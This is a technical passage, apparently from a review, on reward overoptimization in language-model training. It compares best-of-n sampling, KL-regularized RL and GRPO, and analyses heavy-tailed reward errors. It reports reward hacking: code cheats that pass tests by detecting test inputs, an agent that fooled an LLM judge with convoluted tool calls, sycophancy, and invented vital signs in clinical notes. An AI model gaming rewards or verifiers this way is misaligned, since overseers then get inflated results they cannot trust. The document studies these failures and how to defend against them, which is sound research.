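In the experiment that varied the penalty, the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably raise gold reward, so the additional proxy reward was apparently all error. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to their training settings. They also note that PPO discourages large moves away from recent versions of the policy, which slows the drift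 from the original even without an explicit penalty. For reasons they don't know, this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one.

The lack of a penalty probably doesn't fully explain PPO's high KL, because the summarization policies of 2020 had penalties and still had a higher KL than best-of-n at the same reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also cites earlier findings that best-of-n often had a better trade-off between win rate and KL than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is so close to the maximum win rate at its KL that any imperfection in training is enough to produce that result.

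### The 2026 revisit

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much KL a proxy can support given the amount of data behind it. They prove that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

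The limit from K holds because the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), exactly what a tilted policy gains when its reward is normal and free of error. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. About 2pM of those answers suit the prompt, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that reach the same order of gain, so the limit can't be much too high.

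The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many would justify roughly 2.3 more nats. The absolute budget is harder to set because nobody knows p. The limit levels off but never falls, so it describes the best a careful developer could do and doesn't show what happens to one who keeps optimizing.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters for the gold scores and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a curve in √M 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%. The data clearly rule out the last two but hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which explained 99.0%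 and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests on the noise-free data favored √(ln M). Gold scores were not normally distributed on the four prompts they examined, so the fit doesn't seem to depend on the assumption of normal rewards.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with what they call an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and the fits were nearly the same. They gave each of the 8,192 reference answers a weight proportional to exp(reward/β) and calculated the weighted average of the gold scores. The resulting tilted policy can't give an answer outside the sample, and its KL can't exceed ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats. The agreement is evidence that best-of-n and the tilted policy respond to more data in the same way. This part of the study involved no policy training, so it didn't test whether PPO reaches the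 tilted policy. They list policy training as one direction for future work.

The result helps explain the gap that Gao and colleagues found. If reweighting toward the tilted policy and best-of-n behave alike, PPO's extra KL more likely comes from the training process than from the objective. This inference is tentative because Aouad and colleagues compare how peak reward grows with data, not how the methods perform at matched KLs.

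### Recent experiments with trained policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. The current policy writes two stories for a prompt, a proxy judge picks one, and direct preference optimization makes that story more likely relative to the other. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes serves as the gold standard. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes on human-written stories, but this doesn't measure how well it judges stories written by a heavily optimized policy.

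Overoptimization appeared here too. With 4-billion-parameter models as both policy and judge, and a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold Elo rating (computed from pairwise wins) peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict directly, the peak was 961. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues did not test best-of-n, so it is unknown whether it would also have favored the direct judges.

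*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, examines whether a reward model's score predicts its usefulness for best-of-n and PPO, though not at equal KL. For best-of-16, the correlation between the score and average performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding was 0.87 across 113 reward models. For PPO, with 17 reward models, the score separated the poor reward models from the rest, but all the decent ones led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they derived from a different base model than the policy did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds that a reward model's accuracy is more closely related to the outcome of best-of-n than to that of PPO.

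These findings count against using best-of-n to preview training. A reward model that can pick good answers from a fixed set of 16 can still be a poor training signal for a policy that keeps changing in response to it. But best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the reference policy, and the PPO policies may have moved much further, which may explain part of the difference in results.

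### How far KL measures optimization

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They argue that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the KL without raising either the proxy or the gold score. They also argue that a very small, well-chosen change can alter behavior substantially while barely increasing the KL.

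A model that learns to open every answer with the same rare phrase, which adds 6.9 nats of KL, illustrates the first reason. For the second, suppose training raises the probability of one answer from one in a million to one in a hundred. The answer becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the KL is only 0.08 nats. Best-of-2 has a KL of 0.19 nats, more than twice as much, and can at most double the probability of any answer. Averaging KL over prompts can also hide a large change on a single prompt. If a model behaves normally on 999 prompts but on one other always gives an answer that used to appear once in a thousand tries, its average KL is 0.007 nats.

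*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) adds a theoretical argument for expecting policies with a high proxy reward and a low real reward even at moderate KLs. This kind of error is more worrying for an evaluator because a targeted change can go unnoticed, whereas drift unrelated to the reward makes a policy look more optimized than it is, which leads to unnecessary caution.

Within one method, however, KL is a good basis for comparing policies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward varied smoothly with KL, policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL, and runs with and without a KL penalty fell on the same gold reward curve. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) finds that a family of training losses all performed best at the same KL, though each needed a different β to reach it, so a developer choosing when to stop could reuse a KL target across those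 losses more easily than a β value.

KL also contains information that the proxy reward lacks. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) compares several training methods by both proxy reward and GPT-4's judgment. The two sets of win rates were highly correlated, but the proxy win rates agreed with GPT-4's only after they were adjusted for KL. At the same high proxy reward, policies that had moved further from the reference policy were apparently worse.

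KL limits how much a policy can raise the average reward. Experiments have found that reward grows with the square root of KL under both best-of-n and training, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that later theory identified this rate as an upper bound. If the reward is normally distributed, a policy at 0.5 nats can't have raised its average by more than one standard deviation, however it was trained. The limit doesn't hold for heavy-tailed rewards, and it applies only to the average, so a rare answer can still become much more common.

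### Other yardsticks

The most direct alternative is to match the two methods on proxy reward, since both are meant to raise it. Experimenters can find the n that gives the same average proxy reward as the trained policy without running a separate experiment for each n. From one large pool of reference answers, they can estimate the result for every smaller n by weighting each answer by the probability that it would be the best in a random subset of that size. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both use an estimator of this kind.

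Suppose a policy is 10 nats from the reference and its average proxy reward equals that of best-of-64. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach that KL, but best-of-64 gets the same reward with only 3.2 nats, so 6.8 nats of the policy's drift were unnecessary for that reward. Reporting both values of n is more informative than reporting either one, because the gap between them shows this excess.

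Proxy reward has weaknesses too. Scores from different reward models aren't comparable, and equal proxy reward doesn't guarantee equal gold reward, as the early part of the PPO curves showed. If the trained policy scores higher than anything in the pool, the method gives only a lower bound on n.

Win rate doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. A policy that wins a share w of comparisons with the reference matches best-of-n at n = w/(1 − w), so a 98% win rate corresponds to best-of-49. But the estimate of n becomes unreliable as n grows. A policy equivalent to best-of-1,000 loses about one comparison in a thousand, and an evaluator who ran a thousand comparisons might easily see no losses or three. The number of training steps is an even worse measure, because it can only be compared between runs that use the same method and training settings.

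An evaluator can use the samples that give the KL to check whether a policy resembles best-of-n or a tilted policy, by looking at the individual log ratios as well as their average. Under true best-of-n, no answer's log ratio exceeds ln n, and when answers rarely repeat, the standard deviation of the log ratios is (n − 1)/n, which is less than 1 nat for every n. For a tilted policy with normally distributed rewards, the standard deviation is the square root of twice the KL, or 2.4 nats at a KL of 3. Neither standard deviation depends directly on the length of the answers. If a policy at 3 nats has log ratios that vary by 10 nats across answers, it is neither best-of-54 nor a tilted policy of that kind. Most of the variation probably comes from changes in wording and format, but the few answers with the largest ratios are the most worth reading, because training has raised their probability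 the most.

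## Working out what errors in the reward do to each method

Overoptimization curves reflect both the effect of a flawed reward on the ideal policy and the effects of the training process. We can isolate the first by putting wrong scores into the formulas for the tilted policy and best-of-n and comparing the results.

### One inflated score

Suppose the reward model in the three-answer example mistakenly gives the third answer a score of 5 instead of 2. At β = 0.5, the error multiplies that answer's odds under the tilted policy by about 400, so its probability rises from 26% to 99%, and the policy's KL from the reference rises from 0.92 to 4.5 nats. Raising β to 1.25 brings the KL back down to 0.93 nats, but the third answer still has a probability of 33%. Best-of-10 still returns it 10% of the time, because the error doesn't change its rank.

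In that example, the reward model gives too high a score to an answer that really is the best. Suppose instead that the third answer is the worst, with a gold reward of −1, and the reward model scores it at 1.01, just above the second answer. With correct scores, best-of-10 would return the third answer only if all ten draws produced it, which has a probability of 1 in 10^20. With the wrong score, best-of-10 returns it 9.6% of the time. The tilted policy at β = 0.5 returns it only 4.6% of the time, because its score is barely higher than the second answer's.

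Using ranks therefore protects against errors in the size of a score but not against errors in the order. If the reward model ranks a bad answer highest, the only remaining protection is that best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, and this protection weakens as n grows. Best-of-100 would return the bad answer 63% of the time if the base model produced it 1% of the time.

The tilted policy also returns answers with extreme scores more often than best-of-n at the same KL. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 returns an answer from the top 0.01% of reference answers 0.16% of the time. The tilted policy with the same KL does so 3.6% of the time, more than 20 times as often. If a reward model's worst errors are among its highest scores, a KL-regularized policy will return those errors much more often than best-of-n.

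### Errors spread over many answers

Real reward models misjudge most answers. In the simplest case, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. The two methods then lose the same share of their gains. More selection still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy reward. If the error has the same variance as the gold reward, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward, and the gold gain at a given KL is 71% of what an error-free reward would produce.

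*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies other kinds of error. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy score. The gold reward of best-of-n is the average of Q(u) weighted by n × u^(n−1), so it can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. When n is large, it depends mainly on the top of the curve. At n = 64, 47% of the returned answers come from the top 1% of proxy scores, a region that barely affects a reward model's average accuracy.

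Whether Q falls at the top depends on how informative a very high score is. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. A score of 10 then means either a good answer with an error of 9 or a bad answer with an error of 10. The table gives the probability that the answer is good under three kinds of error.

| Proxy score | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Laplace error (scale 1) | Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
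|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

Normal errors become rare so quickly that an error of 10 is far less likely than one of 9. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each additional point, so a higher score adds no information. Student-t errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an answer that scores 100 is hardly more likely to be good than a random one. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that, for any bounded gold reward, best-of-n approaches the highest possible gold reward as n grows if errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and returns to the reference policy's average if they are heavy-tailed.

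Their simulations are consistent with this, but the decline can take many draws to appear. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, gold reward peaked and fell before n = 512 at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A test with a few hundred draws therefore can't rule out heavy tails.

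Even normally distributed errors can cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Suppose again that half the answers are good, and that the error has a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. Best-of-2 returns a good answer 59% of the time, but best-of-11 does so only 46% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random, because the highest scores mostly belong to bad answers with large errors. The tilted policy does worse. Its share of good answers is at most 54% for any β, and is 38% at β = 1, where its KL is close to that of best-of-11.

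*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n in the same terms, as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It also finds that normally distributed scores can lead to reward hacking when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this problem. In one of the failing simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues, the reward model still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

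On real answers, they found such failures to be rare. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and found failures only in code generation. In a separate test on competition mathematics, with 256 answers per problem, they found no clear decline in accuracy when the reward models were given the question. When they withheld the question from one reward model, Tulu, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. These results are reassuring for moderate n but don't extend to the much larger KLs that trained policies can reach.

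### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Heavy-tailed errors do more damage under a KL penalty, because they let a policy get a very high proxy reward while hardly moving from the reference. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probabilities of all answers that score above a high threshold by the same factor, while leaving the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged.

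For example, suppose every proxy reward is at least 1 and the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, so the average reward is 1.5. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average reward by 15, with a KL of only 0.15 nats. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 tries also raises the average by 15, but its KL is 0.0003 nats. In general, as the threshold t rises, the probability needed for a fixed gain shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The KL per unit of that probability grows only with the logarithm of how rare the answers originally were, and for a heavy-tailed reward that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the total KL goes to zero.

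The gold reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves like the reference almost all the time. This step requires the gold reward to be light-tailed, since otherwise the rare answers might be valuable enough to matter, but it doesn't require the errors to be independent of the gold reward. Increasing β doesn't fix the failure either, because for a heavy-tailed reward, Z, the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy, is infinite at every β, so the tilted policy doesn't exist.

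Kwa and colleagues prove that the tilted policy's average gold reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the gold reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the gold reward is unbounded above. They show that independence is essential with an example in which errors occur only for answers of medium quality, so the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from those answers and gold reward stops rising.

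Best-of-n partly shares this failure. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that picks at random among answers above a proxy threshold. For large n, best-of-n is much like this policy with the threshold set to admit the top 1/n of answers. If the errors are independent of the gold reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average gold reward returns to the reference policy's as the threshold rises, so the extra draws are wasted, as they were with the Student-t errors above.

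But best-of-n can't reach a very high proxy reward with almost no KL. In the example with 1/t³, its average proxy reward grows roughly with the cube root of n, so a gain of 15 takes about 1,800 draws and 6.5 nats. An evaluator would notice a drift of 6.5 nats but could easily overlook one of 0.0003 nats.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to answers whose probability has risen a lot. KL is the average of the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the average ratio. The policy with a KL of 0.15 nats in the example has an order-2 divergence of 11.5 nats, so any limit below that would exclude it. For best-of-n, no Rényi divergence exceeds ln n, because no probability ratio exceeds n. The paper uses limits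 of this kind to bound how fast the reward of best-of-n can grow when the tails fall like exp(−t^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. In its experiments, which included attacks on the reward through individual tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

It isn't clear that this happens with current reward models. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. A model with a length limit has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, though they can behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them consistent with light tails. They also used an adversarial method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one was very improbable, so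 giving it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

If the errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think a more likely cause is that errors depend on quality, so that high-error answers tend to be bad ones. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap doesn't remove that dependence, and it creates other problems where extreme outcomes matter. An agent that trades stocks for a capped reward, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

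### When a verifier accepts cheats

A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't produce heavy tails, but it may accept answers it should reject. Suppose, for example, that the reference policy solves a programming problem honestly 5% of the time and passes the tests by a trick, such as detecting the test inputs, 0.1% of the time. Answers that use the trick then make up about 2% of accepted answers. Both methods preserve the relative probabilities of answers with equal reward, so this share stays the same for every n and every β.

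Now suppose the problem is harder, and honest solutions appear only 0.01% of the time while cheats remain at 0.1%. Cheats now make up 91% of accepted answers, again for every n and β, even though the verifier and the tricks are the same as before.

Stronger selection doesn't change the share of passing answers that are cheats, but it makes cheats more frequent overall because they replace answers that would have failed. On the hard problem, best-of-16 passes 1.7% of the time and returns a cheat 1.6% of the time. Best-of-1,000 passes 67% of the time, returning a cheat 61% of the time and an honest solution 6% of the time. A tilted policy with the same pass rate would give the same split. Reported pass rates are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, even if the verifier is nearly perfect on typical ones.

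Tuning n or β can't improve the ratio of honest solutions to cheats, so developers need a stricter verifier or a reference policy that solves the problem honestly more often. Filtering out problems that the reference policy almost never solves also helps. On a problem it solves honestly 20% of the time, cheats that appear 0.1% of the time make up only 0.5% of accepted answers. This calculation describes the ideal policies on a single prompt, but in an actual training run the model could learn a cheat on one problem and apply it to others.

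### Bounds on the loss from an imperfect reward

The examples so far specify the errors exactly, but developers usually know only how large they are on average. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use that average to bound regret, which is the gold reward of some good comparison policy minus the gold reward a method achieves. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound for best-of-n is

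regret ≤ C/n + ε × √n.

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the proxy over answers from the reference. C is the coverage coefficient, the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over answers from the comparison policy. If the comparison policy always gives the same answer, and the reference gives that answer a tenth of the time, C is 10.

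The first term accounts for the chance that none of the n draws is a good answer. The second arises because best-of-n can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most n. The mean squared error can therefore rise by a factor of at most n, and the root-mean-square error by at most √n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is smallest near n = 100, where each term is on the order of 0.1. By n = 10,000 the second term has reached 1, the full range of the reward, so the bound is no longer informative.

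Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the regret of best-of-n does grow with √n. They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of ε√C, which is about 0.008 in this example. They also prove that the regret of best-of-n can't in general shrink as fast as this limit when ε falls, even with the ideal n. It can shrink that fast if the comparison policy makes no answer much more likely than the reference does. A policy that gives only the reference's correct answers, in their original proportions, meets this condition when the pass rate isn't too low, so best-of-n should do well on problems with right and wrong answers.

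The factor-of-n limit does not apply to the tilted policy. At β = 0.1, the policy can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely, so by the same argument it could magnify the root-mean-square error by a factor of up to about 150. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that KL regularization can fail to achieve the best possible guarantee no matter how β is chosen.

Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large probability ratios more severely. The resulting policy multiplies each reference probability by (reward − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight therefore grows linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, inflating the third answer's score from 2 to 5 raises its probability from 4.8% to 10.7%, compared with 26% to 99% under the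 KL penalty. The same β doesn't mean the same amount of selection under both penalties, but the chi-squared policy is clearly less sensitive to the inflated score.

InferenceTimePessimism samples from this policy without training, by drawing answers and accepting each with a probability that depends on its score. Drawing more answers can't push the method's gold reward below a guaranteed level. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds that a pessimistic selection rule can strictly outperform best-of-n when answers are normally distributed and the reward is linear.

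Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models, drawing up to 8,192 answers per question. With the weakest reward model and Phi-3-Mini as the reference, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the noise, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because it used that method's best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. The pessimistic method seems most useful as protection against a poor reward model.

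*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* gives a regret bound for best-of-n that doesn't grow with n, because it uses the largest error on any answer instead of the average. If no score is wrong by more than 0.01, the answer with the highest proxy reward has a gold reward within 0.02 of the best, so unlimited sampling is safe. The paper's bound is much looser than this. With the same error, if the top answers under the proxy and gold rewards each have a reference probability of one in 10,000, the bound is 2, even though regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

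The two results are compatible, since a reward model can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about a few rare answers. Developers can estimate the average error from a sample of reference answers, but they can't measure the largest error that way, so the bound that grows with n is the safer guide. The same paper tested soft best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and choosing more randomly among the n answers reduced the damage.

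### Choosing which answers to check

If the damaging errors are in rare answers, checking a random sample of the reference policy's answers is a poor way to find them. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which answers experts should label before developers correct a judge model and train against it. They assume that training reaches the tilted policy exactly and that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's.

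Envelope sampling considers every reward within a set distance of the judge's. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that the tilted policy for any of these rewards would assign to it. It then samples answers in proportion to those probabilities, so the labels go to answers that training might make common. This is equivalent to sampling from the policy that training on the uncorrected judge would produce, with extra weight on the rarer answers.

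In a simplified model, the reference policy gives one of K bad answers with total probability s, and the judge overrates all of them. Finding them all with envelope sampling takes on the order of K ln K labels, and no sampling scheme can do better. Sampling from the reference policy takes about 1/s times as many labels.

An experiment on sycophancy gave almost exactly this ratio. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues allowed only the correct answer and the user's answer, so they could calculate the tilted policy exactly. At a penalty strength of 0.25, optimization raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 envelope labels reduced it to 2.1%.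 Labelling both answers to all 58 questions took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary draws.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, so inventing vital signs could raise a note's score. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When the eight notes were envelope samples instead, the share fell to 1.0%. A stronger language model, not physicians, supplied the labels and the final ratings.

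The equivalent for best-of-n is to label the highest-scoring answers in each batch. Gui, Shao and colleagues did this with their pools of 32 answers, lowering n whenever the four top-scoring answers were on average less accurate than the whole pool. They chose the new n on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other. The rule did about as well as soft best-of-n and identified the tasks on which a reward model was failing. It can't detect errors in answers too rare to appear in the pool. Envelope sampling can reach rarer answers because it starts from the tilted policy, but it relies on the true reward being close to the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this.

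## Judging whether training against a verifier selects harder than sampling

Training against a verifier can make a model frequently produce answers that no practical amount of sampling would have found, but this doesn't mean that most training runs do so. When the reward is 0 or 1, best-of-n can match the ideal policy with a modest n on any prompt that the reference policy solves fairly often. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether training finds rare successes and whether what the model learns from them on one prompt carries over to others.

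### How repeated updates add up

A KL penalty limits the total tilt only if the reference policy stays fixed. If developers reset the reference to the current policy and continue training, the tilts accumulate. Each round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), so after M rounds the combined factor is exp(M × reward/β). M rounds at penalty strength β therefore have the same target as a single round at β/M.

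In the three-answer example, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, four rounds at β = 1 end at the tilted policy for β = 0.25. Each round moves the policy between 0.12 and 0.30 nats from that round's reference. These moves add up to 0.86 nats, but the final policy is 3.67 nats from the original. A developer who tracked only the KL from the current reference would see 0.15 nats in the last round and might conclude that the policy had hardly moved.

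*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in image generators. They warn that drift builds up when the reference follows the current model too closely, and that this can amplify reward hacking. They add a second penalty to keep the model close to its pretrained version. The same algebra applies to language models, though the paper's experiments don't include any.

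Many language-model teams have dropped the KL penalty, while *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes GRPO runs with a KL coefficient of 0.01 against the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a β of 0.01, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of passing by e^100, or about 10^43, so a penalty this weak hardly changes the target.

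### GRPO's implicit target

GRPO also selects harder than its β suggests, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences. If the policy that generated the answers passes with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). A passing answer's advantage exceeds a failing answer's by 1 divided by that standard deviation. The policy that maximizes average advantage minus the KL penalty therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of passing by

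exp(1/(β × √(p(1 − p)))),

where the plain tilt would multiply them by exp(1/β). The standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so GRPO behaves as if β were at most half its stated value. When p is 1%, it behaves as if β were a tenth of that value.

GRPO's target moves during training because p changes. Suppose the reference policy passes 10% of the time and β = 1. The plain tilt's target is a pass rate of 23%. GRPO's target starts at 76%, drops to 53% once the policy has reached that level, and settles at 45%. At β = 0.5, the plain tilt's target is 45%, while GRPO's climbs to nearly 100%.

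Each of these targets is still a tilt of the original reference policy, because the formula depends on the latest policy only through its pass rate. GRPO's target therefore preserves the reference's relative probabilities of correct answers, as best-of-n does, and the tilt doesn't accumulate unless developers also reset the reference.

Mroueh's derivation leaves out GRPO's clipping and assumes that every round reaches its target, which real training may not do. In his experiment, he trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for one pass through a set of school mathematics problems at β = 0.1. At that setting, the formula predicts a pass rate of almost 100% on any question that the starting model answers correctly at least 2% of the time. The average pass rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. He attributes the shortfall to computational and statistical errors, and a longer run might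 have reduced it, but training selected far less strongly than its objective specified.

### Learning across prompts

Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, whereas training on one prompt can change the answers to others. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that passes the tests on any programming problem. Best-of-16 returns the trick on at most 0.16% of queries. A training run that draws 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems samples the trick 1.6 times per pass through the data, on average. If the trick is the only success in its group, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, the largest possible in a group of 16. Because all prompts share the same model parameters, the trick may then appear more often in the next pass and earn more reward.

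Habits do carry over in this way. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on the AIME, an American competition. The trained model typically began with "Alright, I have this problem". Its 16 answers to a problem had 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The opening is harmless, but a method of fooling the verifier could spread in the same way.

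Training can also build up an answer in stages. Suppose a trick combines three unusual moves, each of which the reference policy makes once in 1,000 answers, independently of the others. The combination appears once in a billion answers, so best-of-n needs about 700 million draws for an even chance of finding it. But if some easy problems reward the first move alone and others reward the first two, training can make each move common before an answer has to include the next one to earn reward.

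*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for AI agents, reports a similar case. An agent trained with the tests' verifier as its reward learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The strings overwhelmed the language model that served as judge, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a check on the output's style stopped the exploit.

### Limits on what training can select

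For a binary verifier, accumulated tilting can't go beyond Dymetman's filtered model, whose KL is ln(1/success rate). On a prompt with a 10% success rate, ten rounds at β = 1 raise the success rate to 99.96% at a KL of 2.3 nats. Best-of-74 does the same, so even with repeated resets, an ideal policy on such a prompt selects no harder than best-of-n with a moderate n.

At a success rate of one in 10,000, matching that result would take about 78,000 draws, so this is where training could outdo sampling. But the policy learns only from successes it samples. If the policy doesn't change, a run that samples 16 answers on each of ten visits to the prompt has a 1.6% chance of producing even one success. So improvement on such a prompt has to come almost entirely from what the policy learns on other prompts.

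The case for harder selection therefore depends on transfer, and the evidence on transfer is mixed. In Mroueh's experiment, the success rate hardly changed on questions that the starting model never solved, as his theory predicts. But he trained a small model for a short time and plotted only a few randomly chosen questions. Larger models may transfer more.

A second argument on this side is that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on fixed example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the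 models trained with reinforcement learning had moved much less from the original model than the supervised ones and kept more of their other abilities.

On the chemistry task, they compared four training methods to find the cause. The two that learned from the current policy's own answers moved the policy little, including one that only fine-tuned on the correct answers. The two that learned from outside answers moved it much further, including one that also used wrong answers as negative examples. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training penalized wrong ones.

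They prove that, with a binary reward, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest KL from its starting point among all policies that always succeed. If the model can represent every distribution, this policy is the filtered model. The objective alone doesn't single it out at β = 0.

However, the proof relies on strong assumptions. The set of available policies must be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members, and a neural network doesn't guarantee this. The proof also treats learning as a series of exact steps, each of which keeps only the successes and fits the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. For example, if a model had one adjustable score per answer, plain gradient ascent would raise the score of a common correct answer faster than that of a rare one, changing their relative odds.

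The experiments don't quite test the theorem either, because Shenfeld and colleagues mainly measure KL in the opposite direction, averaging over the original model's answers. The filtered model never gives a failing answer, so in that direction its KL from any reference policy that sometimes fails is infinite. In a small image-labelling task where they could calculate the closest successful policy, fine-tuning on that policy's labels preserved more of the old abilities than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning apparently hadn't reached that policy.

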